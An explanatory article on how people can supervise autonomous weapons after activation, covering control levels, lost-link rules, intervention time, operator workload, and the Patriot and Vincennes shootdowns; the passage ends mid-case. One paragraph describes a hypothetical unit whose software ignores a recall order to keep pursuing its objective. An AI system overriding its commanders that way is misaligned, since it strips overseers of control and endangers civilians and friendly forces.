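# Human supervision of autonomous weapons after activation

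## What happens after an autonomous weapon is activated, and where can a person still be involved?

An autonomous weapon system, once a person switches it on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons need not be new or sophisticated. Examples include a naval mine that explodes when a hull touches it, a shipboard gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles, and a drone that circles over enemy territory until a radar starts transmitting, then attacks it. Governments have discussed limits on these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade and still have no agreed definition. Much of the dispute concerns the time between activation and the strike, which can be seconds or hours. During that time, a person may or may not be watching and able to stop the weapon.

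The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war and advises states on it, describes how an autonomous weapon works in three steps in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, revised in March 2026. A person activates the weapon, which then needs no further human action to select and attack a target. Its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, weight, sound or radio emissions. If the measurements match a target profile, which is a general description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, they trigger a strike. Artificial intelligence may do the matching, but a simple fuse can do it too.

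The person who activates the weapon has therefore chosen a target description and an area, and will usually learn only afterwards what fitted the description, where, and when. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive governing such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), uses nearly the same definition but excludes mines.

### One engagement, from design to strike

Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a convenient example. It is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that waits over an area and dives on a target when it finds one, and its targets are the radars of air-defence systems. In its brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), the company sells the drone as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". CEPA, a think tank in Washington, puts its time over the search area at up to nine hours. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*,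 caution that it remains unclear whether any military has fielded weapons like Harpy in an autonomous mode. If one did, an engagement would go roughly like this:

1. Long before the mission, engineers settle which radar emissions make up the target profile. Testers can try it out and military lawyers can object to it.
2. A commander decides to use the weapon over a particular area, on the intelligence available that day.
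3. An operator launches the drone. This is activation, even if the first matching signal is hours away.
4. The drone circles while its seeker scans for emissions. Over a working data link, somebody could call it back on learning, say, that the enemy has parked a radar beside a hospital.
5. A signal matches the profile. Over the same link, a person could examine the match and refuse it.
6. The drone dives. If the design allows it, a person could still break off the attack.
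7. The warhead explodes. People can assess the damage and change the plan for the next launch, but this strike is beyond anyone's reach.

No one can intervene in steps four to six with a fire-and-forget weapon. This is a design choice, and the same manufacturer, IAI, also offers a smaller drone with a "man in the loop" to avoid collateral damage and the ability to abort an attack and try again (*MINI HARPY*, 2025). That drone can fly for an hour and has a range of 100 kilometres. IAI also advertises automatic search and engagement for it, so the operator's role may well vary between missions.

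An autonomous weapon can begin searching for a target some time after launch. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, describes a munition that flies to an area, turns on its own seeker and runs an image classifier on successive pictures until it identifies a Russian tank, which it then destroys. Nobody can recall the munition after launch. Activation still happens at launch, because the seeker turns on without human action. If an operator had to send a signal to start the search, activation would happen with that signal, and the operator would have another chance to reconsider during the flight.

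### Five levels of human involvement

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the campaign group International Committee for Robot Arms Control, took a scale from research on how people supervise machines and applied it to weapons. His scale, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), has five levels. The table follows the slightly altered version in Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* and adds the popular terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop.

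| Level | What the person and the program do | Popular term |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | In the loop |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve before the attack | In the loop |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override or abort | On the loop |
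| L5 | A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation | Out of the loop |

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) describes a human as "in the loop" when the machine stops and waits for approval, and "on the loop" when it continues unless somebody halts it. If the operator is distracted or the radio fails, the attack therefore does not happen at level 3 (in the loop) but goes ahead at level 4 (on the loop).

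Amoroso and Tamburrini changed the wording of level 4. In Sharkey's original, the program selects a target and a human has a restricted time to veto the attack, which suggests a countdown before each shot. The altered version also covers a gun that is already firing at a salvo of rockets while its operator stands ready to stop it. That is closer to the defences against incoming fire that Amoroso and Tamburrini have in mind: the American Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS.

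Levels 4 and 5 differ only in whether someone can override the weapon. A level 4 gun that loses the cable to its operator's console becomes a level 5 weapon. Its sensors and target profile stay the same, and it fires at the same things at the same moments as it would have if the operator had not intervened. The U.S. Department of Defense accordingly treats the "operator-supervised" weapon as one kind of autonomous weapon, designed so that operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

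That last phrase sets a time limit, and so does Scharre's definition of full autonomy. He calls a system fully autonomous when the operator cannot observe its behaviour and correct it "in sufficient time". A weapon whose stop button always works too late is still at level 5, even if its manual calls it supervised. So a supervised autonomous weapon is one that a person watches and can stop in time to change the outcome. If nobody can do this, the weapon is unsupervised, which is what "fully autonomous" ought to mean.

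The level also depends more on how a weapon is used than on its model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can carry out a whole mission by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on each target, which is level 3. Presumably a change of settings and orders could move such a drone down the table without much new engineering.

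### Neighbouring weapons and tools

A remotely piloted drone belongs at level 1 because its operator steers it, picks the target and fires. The operator may sit thousands of kilometres away, but that distance does not affect how autonomous the weapon is.

Terminal guidance causes more confusion. An operator marks a target, often on a video screen, and the munition steers itself through the last part of the flight. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the targets and, according to Just Security, the drones could continue after losing the radio signal. Nobody could stop a drone in the last seconds after it lost the signal, just as nobody can stop a Harpy. But a person had already chosen its target, and the ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous merely because it locks on to a pre-defined target.

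Under the American directive, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, but a model of tank does not count as such a group. An order to destroy a particular column of tanks on a particular road therefore meets this requirement, while an order to destroy any tank of a given type within ten kilometres does not.

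Just Security describes an awkward case in between. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks nearby, it is doubtful that anyone has selected those targets in the sense the directive requires. The White House has since told the Pentagon in a memorandum to review and update the directive, so this distinction may change.

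Decision-support software may analyse intelligence and propose a list of buildings or vehicles to target, but a person then orders the strike, using whatever weapon is available. The ICRC leaves these systems outside its definition of autonomous weapons. They can fail badly, and an officer who approves every suggestion adds little oversight, but a person still makes a decision before the strike.

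### Three meanings of "operator presence"

Arguments about whether an operator should be "present" easily become confused, because the word can mean being at the scene, having a working link to the weapon, or paying attention to it. Any of these can occur without the others. A soldier who launches a fire-and-forget drone from the edge of the battlefield is at the scene but has no link to the drone, while an operator in another country with a live video feed and an abort command has a link but is far away. A sailor at the console of a shipboard gun is at the scene and has a link, but may be paying attention to a different alarm.

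The U.S. Department of Defense exempts certain operator-supervised defensive weapons from its special review by senior officials, even when the weapon is not at the base it protects.

An operator's attention is harder to specify than a communication link such as a cable or radio frequency. Sharkey asks that the commander or operator take an active mental part in the attack, know the situation in the target area, notice changes since the planning, and have time to deliberate and a way to abort quickly. He gives the example of a man firing a rifle who looks like a fighter until a wider view shows that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. An operator with only a narrow camera image could miss that context, however closely they watched.

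The supervision that separates level 4 from level 5 requires both a link to the weapon and a person paying attention. That person does not strictly need to be at the scene, though being there can help them see what the sensors miss.

### The law that applies throughout

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties fight an armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Three of its principles matter most here.

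Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves. Objects such as tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, while others become military objectives only through their use, such as a hotel where troops are staying, and can lose that status when the troops leave.

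Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test depends on what was reasonably foreseeable when people planned and launched the attack.

As precautions, attackers must do what is feasible to verify their targets and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must also give warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. The duty to cancel or suspend becomes contentious once nobody can communicate with the weapon.

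People must make all of these judgements, and with an autonomous weapon they must make them early. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, though it acknowledges that others disagree, and that the user must make these judgements then for every strike that might follow, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active. The difficulty depends heavily on the target profile. The ICRC's examples are a type of enemy submarine, whose signature a merchant ship is unlikely to match, and utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which look much like the trucks in which civilians are fleeing.

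### How armed forces use these weapons now

According to the ICRC, armed forces currently use autonomous weapons typically against missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships, in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. The standard examples are defensive. Close-in weapon systems shoot down missiles just before they arrive, and active protection systems do a similar job for vehicles. Many of the weapons stay in one position. Almost all have an operator who supervises in real time and can intervene, so on this account level 4 is normal and level 5 is rare.

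That is probably right about defensive guns and interceptors, but it is less certain for drones. The ICRC gives no count to support "almost all", and the source it cites on supervised defences is a working paper from February 2015. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that makers advertise most of them as having a human in the loop, a two-way data link and a way to call off the strike. But they relied on public material, much of it promotional, and they complain that it reveals little about the quality of control in the field.

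In February 2025, however, Russia began using a drone called the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence describes as autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets where jamming has cut off radio control. An earlier claim that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone acted autonomously in Libya remains disputed, and the manufacturer rejects it. The ICRC sees the limits loosening as militaries invest in swarms, offensive loitering munitions and weapons for a wider range of targets.

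Mines are an old exception, because usually no one watches them after they are laid. A mine has a sensor and a crude target profile, such as pressure or contact. Armed forces have used mines with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, and the ICRC calls the humanitarian consequences unacceptable. States tried to compensate for the missing operator. A 1907 convention required certain naval contact mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. Rules adopted in 1996 for landmines added fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some of them could stay live. A year later, a large majority of states concluded that such measures were not enough for mines that a person sets off, and banned those mines.

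## How can a person supervise a weapon that is already running?

The old rules on mines required limits built into the weapon or marked out around it to compensate for the lack of an operator. With newer autonomous weapons, a military can also keep a person connected to the weapon while it runs. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, concludes that most situations will call for both such limits and a connected person, along with measures to keep civilians out of the area.

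A connected person can only help within the intervention window, the time between the first sign that a strike would be wrong and the last moment when somebody can stop it. Scharre quotes an account of an American air crew who used most of their window in April 1999, on a mission to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. A crew member steered their weapon, an AGM-130, from the aircraft by watching an infrared picture from the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the crew member steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed the outline of an Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

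The AGM-130 was not autonomous, but the supervisor of an autonomous weapon would need what this crew had: a picture, a working link, a weapon that still responded, and a few seconds to act.

### What a connected operator can do

An operator can watch a running weapon through a status feed, which gives its position, fuel, mode and remaining ammunition, or through a sensor feed, which carries what its camera or radar picks up and usually needs much more bandwidth. With status alone, an operator can see that a drone is inside its assigned area but not that a bus has stopped next to the target. Boulanin and colleagues draw a similar contrast between seeing a target directly or on video and seeing it as an abstract mark on a radar screen. The U.S. Department of Defense requires "transparent feedback on system status" in its directive. When the link fails, the operator has only the last information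 received, which is soon out of date.

**Vetoing a strike.** For a veto to work, the weapon has to display its next target and hold fire for a set time. The operator needs a picture good enough to judge the target, and the veto has to reach the weapon before the countdown ends. Latency, the delay between the operator's decision and the weapon's response, shortens the time available to decide. Boulanin and colleagues put it at anything from milliseconds to minutes. Because the weapon fires unless the operator vetoes the strike, it will still fire if the link breaks. Designers can reverse this by making a lost connection cancel the countdown, but then a jammer can stop the weapon from firing.

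**Aborting an attack.** A person can abort an attack that has begun only if the weapon can still be steered or a signal can disarm its warhead, and if it has somewhere harmless to come down. Scharre notes that a crew could also abort a satellite-guided bomb if it had a network connection and they could see the target area just before impact. With earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, operators flew the weapon for most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security. The weapon could keep pursuing the chosen target after the connection dropped. If an abort signal fails to arrive, the strike goes ahead.

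A supervisor can end the whole mission by recalling the weapon, but the weapon needs enough fuel to get back and a way to land, or at least a safe place to crash. If the link is down, the order won't reach it, although designers can program the weapon to return by itself when it loses contact.

The weapon must also carry out the orders it receives. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical unit with the objective to "defend at all costs". When the situation calms down, commanders order it back, but its software treats the order as conflicting with the objective and the unit carries on. This risk applies to weapons whose software weighs orders against goals, not to a drone with a simple return command. A separate circuit that disarms the warhead, whatever the software computes, would be a sensible protection.

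An operator can authorise a weapon for a set number of strikes, say two, after which it holds fire until somebody authorises more. The American directive sets a similar limit on time and place. A weapon must complete an engagement within the period and area that its commander and operator intended, and otherwise end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Scharre compares a person who approves each engagement to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange, which halts trading after a sharp fall so that one error does not set off the next. An allowance of two strikes is a weaker safeguard, since both can go wrong before anyone has to check. But it stops the weapon even if communications fail, because the weapon holds fire once it has used up its allowance.

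### Rules for a lost link

Designers therefore have to decide what a weapon will do when nobody can reach it. Scharre distinguishes three rules for uncrewed vehicles:

- **Fail-safe:** the vehicle attacks only targets that people have already approved, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming.
- **Fail-dangerous:** it still attacks only approved targets, but may use limited lethal force to defend itself.
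- **Fail-deadly:** it may attack new targets that nobody has approved.

The choice matters because some weapons become autonomous only when they lose contact. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes such systems as a contingency, with limits on how much autonomy they have and when it starts, and expresses little concern about them. But an enemy with a jammer can decide when the weapon switches from remote control to autonomy. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost communications, the 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive did not allow it to select and attack targets that an operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive replaced that text.

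*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score for human control of cyber weapons. A weapon gets 1 for override if a designated operator can abort at any time, 0.5 if the abort depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and 0 if there is no way to abort. Nearly every radio-controlled drone near a capable enemy would get 0.5. That seems too high, because the enemy will try to block the channel just when the operator needs it.

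Supervising a weapon over a cable is much safer than supervising it remotely. Today's supervised defensive guns and missiles are mostly on ships, bases and vehicles with people aboard, where the connection is wired and, as Scharre points out, the crew can physically disable the weapon. A remote supervisor can stop the weapon only through software, so a single hack could both cause wrongful strikes and lock the supervisor out.

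Scharre thinks cutting the link to the weapon to keep hackers out is a strange choice. Malicious software can still get in during maintenance, for example on a USB stick, and without the link nobody could correct the weapon after launch.

### Limits that work without a link

The alternative is to set limits before launch. These keep working when the radio fails, though each depends on something else.

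A limit on where a weapon may attack works only if the weapon's position is reliably known. This is automatic for a gun bolted to a deck, but a drone usually depends on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam or falsify. Planners can add a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals, but its accuracy depends on their map.

A limit on **duration** is probably the most robust kind, because it needs little more than a clock. It also restricts how far the situation can depart from what the planners expected. For this reason, Boulanin and colleagues want strict limits on duration, and even tighter limits on targets and area for any weapon that must run for a long time.

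A limit on **target type** works only if the weapon has good sensors and the target looks different from civilian objects. It does not account for a change in the target's status, such as when soldiers abandon a truck and a family drives off in it. Boulanin and colleagues therefore argue that a target profile based on technical features is not enough on its own.

A limit on the **number of engagements** needs a counter or just a small magazine. A single-use munition can hit one thing at most. The limit caps the number of mistakes but doesn't prevent the first one.

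**Self-destruction** blows the weapon up or crashes it after a set time, when it leaves a set area, or if it malfunctions. It needs a trigger that still works on a damaged weapon, and the explosion can hurt people. **Self-neutralisation** disables the weapon, for instance through its fuse, but leaves the explosive for somebody to find and clear. Both work without communications. A designer could also make loss of the communications link the trigger, but an enemy could then destroy a whole fleet by jamming the link, so militaries have good reason to prefer a timer.

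Armed forces can also control the area around a weapon, using exclusion zones at sea or in the air and fences and warnings on land. Somebody has to enforce these for as long as the weapon is active.

All these limits depend on the planners' forecast of who will be in the area while the weapon runs. Someone supervising the weapon live can notice if the forecast was wrong.

### How many seconds are available?

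In a hypothetical case, a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second. The missile will arrive in about 67 seconds, but the ship cannot intercept it in the last 2 kilometres, so it has only the 60 seconds the missile takes to cover the first 18. If the operator needs 15 seconds to assess what the radar shows, 45 seconds remain to decide and act.

| Detection distance | Missile speed | Time to arrival | Time left after assessment |
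|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 300 m/s | 67 s | 45 s |
| 20 km | 900 m/s | 22 s | 5 s |
| 5 km | 300 m/s | 17 s | None (5 s too late) |
| 5 km | 900 m/s | 6 s | None (12 s too late) |

Late detection reduces the time for a human decision as much as high speed does. A missile that appears over the horizon at 5 kilometres leaves no time for one, even at the lower speed. These figures also overstate the time available, because they leave out the time an interceptor needs to reach the missile and assume a single missile. An operator who spends 15 seconds on each missile could assess only four in the 60 seconds available in the first row.

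The operator also has those 45 seconds only if the ship's weapon holds fire. Otherwise, the operator can stop only the shots after the first. Waiting may save a friendly aircraft misidentified as a missile, but it puts the ship at risk if the missile is real.

Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, suggests in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that autonomous systems may also need to be designed and used at human speed. This does not help a ship under attack much, because its crew cannot choose the speed of the incoming missile. It is far more practical for an attacker. A loitering drone that has found a parked vehicle can often circle for another minute while somebody looks at the picture. Scharre likewise thinks that for many uses a person could approve each target without much delay, because munitions already steer themselves and the person only has to give approval.

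### How many weapons can one person supervise?

Even with enough time for each decision, an operator may have too many decisions to make. A simple estimate of the workload is:

Workload = weapons × decisions per hour × seconds per decision ÷ 3,600

Suppose each weapon requires 6 decisions an hour and each decision takes 40 seconds. An operator supervising ten weapons is busy for 40 minutes of every hour, a workload of 0.67. Twenty weapons require 80 minutes of work per hour, a workload of 1.33, so the operator falls another 20 minutes behind every hour.

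The break-even point is 15 weapons, but long delays begin with fewer because decisions arrive irregularly. If they arrive at random, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 40 seconds with ten weapons and about 280 seconds with 14, before the operator begins to look. A 40-second wait would use up nearly all of the 45 seconds in the easiest missile case above. The estimate also assumes that the operator's attention never lapses, which is unrealistic.

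A military can respond by adding operators. It can also cut the number of decisions or the time spent on each, which keeps an operator at the console but reduces supervision. A better option is to concentrate attention where it is most needed. Boulanin and colleagues observe that a weapon may need less supervision on the way to its target area than when it is armed and searching. This helps unless the weapons all arrive at once, as a swarm would.

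The same study reports a much more demanding staffing rule from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke. The number of people needed equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads, plus one safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people. By contrast, Just Security quotes the drone maker Anduril on "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator".

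Part of this gap comes from disagreement about what the supervisor's job includes. Murphy and Burke want different people to monitor the targets, the surroundings and the machines themselves, while the workload formula counts only decisions that the weapon refers to a person. One operator may be able to handle the decisions that ten drones refer, but would have little chance of noticing a problem that the drones did not flag.

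### How much harm can a failing weapon do before somebody stops it?

Scharre's 2016 report treats supervision as a matter of safety. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that an autonomous weapon can attack lawfully in most conditions, and asks what happens when it fails. The risk depends on the probability of a failure and its consequences. The consequences depend on what he calls damage potential, the damage a failing weapon could do before an operator can correct it. Damage potential grows with the weapon's power, speed of attack, ammunition and range, and with the number of civilians or friendly forces nearby. It also grows with the delay between the start of the failure and its correction.

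He compares four weapons that attack radars and could all use the same seeker and software:

- **HARM**, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and a crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. A faulty seeker could hit something else only if that object came into its narrow view during the flight.
- **Harpy** can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, by Scharre's figure, so it is more likely to come across a wrong target. Each drone can still hit only one. Operators can stop launching more, but may be unable to recall those already in the air.
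- **A reusable drone that asks for approval** could also search a wide area. But a person would check every target, and could halt the attacks after a mistake.
- **A reusable drone that needs no approval** could carry several missiles and stay up for 8 to 24 hours. If its targeting failed, it could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

The two reusable drones are hypothetical. The comparison is useful because all four cases have the same fault and differ only in the opportunity to do harm and to correct the fault.

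Expected harm roughly equals the rate of wrongful strikes multiplied by the delay before a stop. For example, a fleet might have 50 drones with four missiles each, and a software fault might make each drone attack a wrong target every ten minutes. Supervisors should expect about 10 wrongful strikes if they stop the fleet after two minutes, and about 50 if they stop it after ten. If nobody can intervene, the drones run out of missiles after 40 minutes and 200 wrongful strikes.

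The size of the fleet matters because its weapons share software and can all make the same mistake at once. Scharre writes that people make mistakes too, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one in the same way at the same time. He also warns against trusting a low error rate, because a weapon that wrongly attacks friendly forces once in 10,000 encounters would do so about 100 times in a million encounters.

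Scharre's real-world example is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 with people in the loop. Those people failed to prevent the errors, but they regained control and halted the system before it could repeat them. Scharre thinks the main value of a human fail-safe is that it limits the damage from a failure that may already have happened.

The argument is persuasive for fleets of reusable drones but less so for small, single-use munitions, which can do only limited damage even without supervision. It also rests largely on reasoning and analogies with nuclear plants and stock markets rather than measured failure rates for autonomous weapons. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. In 2016, nobody had the data to determine whether that would outweigh the occasional mass failure.

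Supervision also helps little if the failure happens faster than the supervisor can react. Scharre gives the example of an inattentive driver in a self-driving car, in dense traffic at highway speed. He calls giving that driver a steering wheel "merely the illusion of control".

Multiplying rate by delay also misses cases in which the first strike does most of the harm. Scharre imagines an armed drone patrolling during a crisis and attacking a genuine military target before its government has decided to fight. Stopping the drone after one strike could be too late to prevent a war. Only a veto or a requirement for approval before the strike would help.

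### Which missions allow live supervision?

Live supervision is most practical in the defence of ships, bases and vehicles, where operators are nearby and have a wired connection to the weapon. By Scharre's count, at least 30 countries had such defences with a supervised automatic mode in 2016. An operator may have time to veto a shot at a slow missile detected far away. If the missile is fast or detected late, the operator can only stop a weapon that is already firing, so limits set beforehand have to protect friendly aircraft from the first shots.

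The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, uses both methods. It automatically marks out a no-fire sector around friendly aircraft, and a person verifies each target before the system fires.

A person can also supervise attacks by loitering munitions and armed drones as they happen, if the communications link holds and each operator has few enough weapons to watch. Time is often less of a problem because the drone can wait. Jamming does not always prevent supervision. Scharre suggests that people in nearby crewed vehicles could approve targets over short-range links that resist jamming, and an image of the target and its surroundings needs relatively little bandwidth.

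A person can control fire-and-forget weapons, many underwater weapons and drones sent deep into heavily jammed areas only through limits set beforehand. These limits are most credible for short missions against purely military objects, well away from civilians. Boulanin and colleagues accept that weapons aimed at objects might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances like these.

They are much stricter about weapons aimed at people. A soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment, and limits on area, time or target profile are unlikely to account for this. They therefore expect such weapons to always need human supervision or direct control. If they are right, no one should send an autonomous anti-personnel weapon on a mission where the communications link is likely to fail, unless the weapon stops attacking when it loses contact.

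## Do human supervisors catch a weapon's mistakes?

Even with a working link to the weapon and a few seconds to intervene, a supervisor must first recognise that something is wrong. Much of the evidence on whether people do so comes from air defence, where crews have supervised highly automated weapons since the 1980s. Governments investigated when those weapons killed allies or civilians.

The American Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it holds fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it, which is level 4 on Sharkey's scale. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to fight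 off a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. That caution faded after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the error to the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and which the Tornado's descent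 fitted.

The crew did check the aircraft by sending an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft should automatically reply with a code, but they got no answer. The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The missile battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The software already used the lack of a reply as one of the criteria for identifying hostile missiles, so the check gave the crew little additional evidence.

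The crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace, although better evidence existed elsewhere. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

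The board puts the crew's decision time at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how well people could operate the system, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. Even a minute is short for a crew that has to find out from someone else whose aircraft it is.

After this, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone could check the target again before firing. This safeguard failed on 2 April, when Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false report to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that such "ghost tracks" could appear when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft.

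The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found an American F/A-18, which the missile hit, killing the pilot. The director either did not know that "ready" now meant "fire" or forgot it under pressure.

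In between, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and fired at it. Nobody was hurt.

Scharre's point that people regained control before Patriot could repeat its errors needs qualifying, because their first attempt at control created the conditions for the second shootdown. The Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, only after that shootdown. Patriot did not fire again in that phase of the war, but there were also no more Iraqi missiles to shoot down.

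### What the inquiries blamed

The official American findings focused on the incidents themselves. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command concluded the crew who hit the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, after a transponder failure. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a finding that two batteries had misidentified the F/A-18 and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18.

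The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot system as a whole. It found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that batteries had weak links to other air defences. It also found that the operating method was poorly suited to the war. The protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

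With those numbers, trusting the software is dangerous even when it is very accurate. If it wrongly classified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so roughly three alarms in ten would be false. At one error in 1,000 flights, there would be 41 false alarms, and more than eight alarms in ten would be false. An operator who knows only that the software is right 99.9 per cent of the time could easily assume that an alarm is almost certainly real. By Hawley's count, Patriot units actually engaged 11 targets, two of which were friendly aircraft.

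The crews were poorly prepared to doubt an alarm. Officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified targets, but according to Hawley, these findings were not incorporated into training or procedures. The Army's own board criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training.

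Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he is not a neutral judge, and his analysis is a reconstruction from documents and interviews. But the British board and the Defense Science Board reached similar views on training and trust. The two shootdowns are solid evidence that trained people can fail to catch a weapon's mistakes, but they don't establish how often this happens, because nobody has published a count of the times a crew correctly held fire.

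### When the data was right and the crew was wrong

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civilian airfield. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft, but the crew identified it and the captain decided to fire. The case is therefore evidence of how well people interpret information from a working system under pressure, which a supervisor must also do before deciding whether to overrule an autonomous weapon.

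The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew had reported.

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported by the crew afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,900 feet at launch, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
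| IFF signal | Mode III only | Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |

The misidentification began with one brief military IFF reply. The operator had aimed the query at the area of the airfield, and it did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Once an operator had announced an F-14, most of the team treated the airliner as one, though an officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this.

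The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and spent much of that time on the gunboats. In the last minute, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending. The captain's senior air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft, judged that it was not a threat after considering its course, its lack of radar emissions and how little an F-14 could do to a ship.

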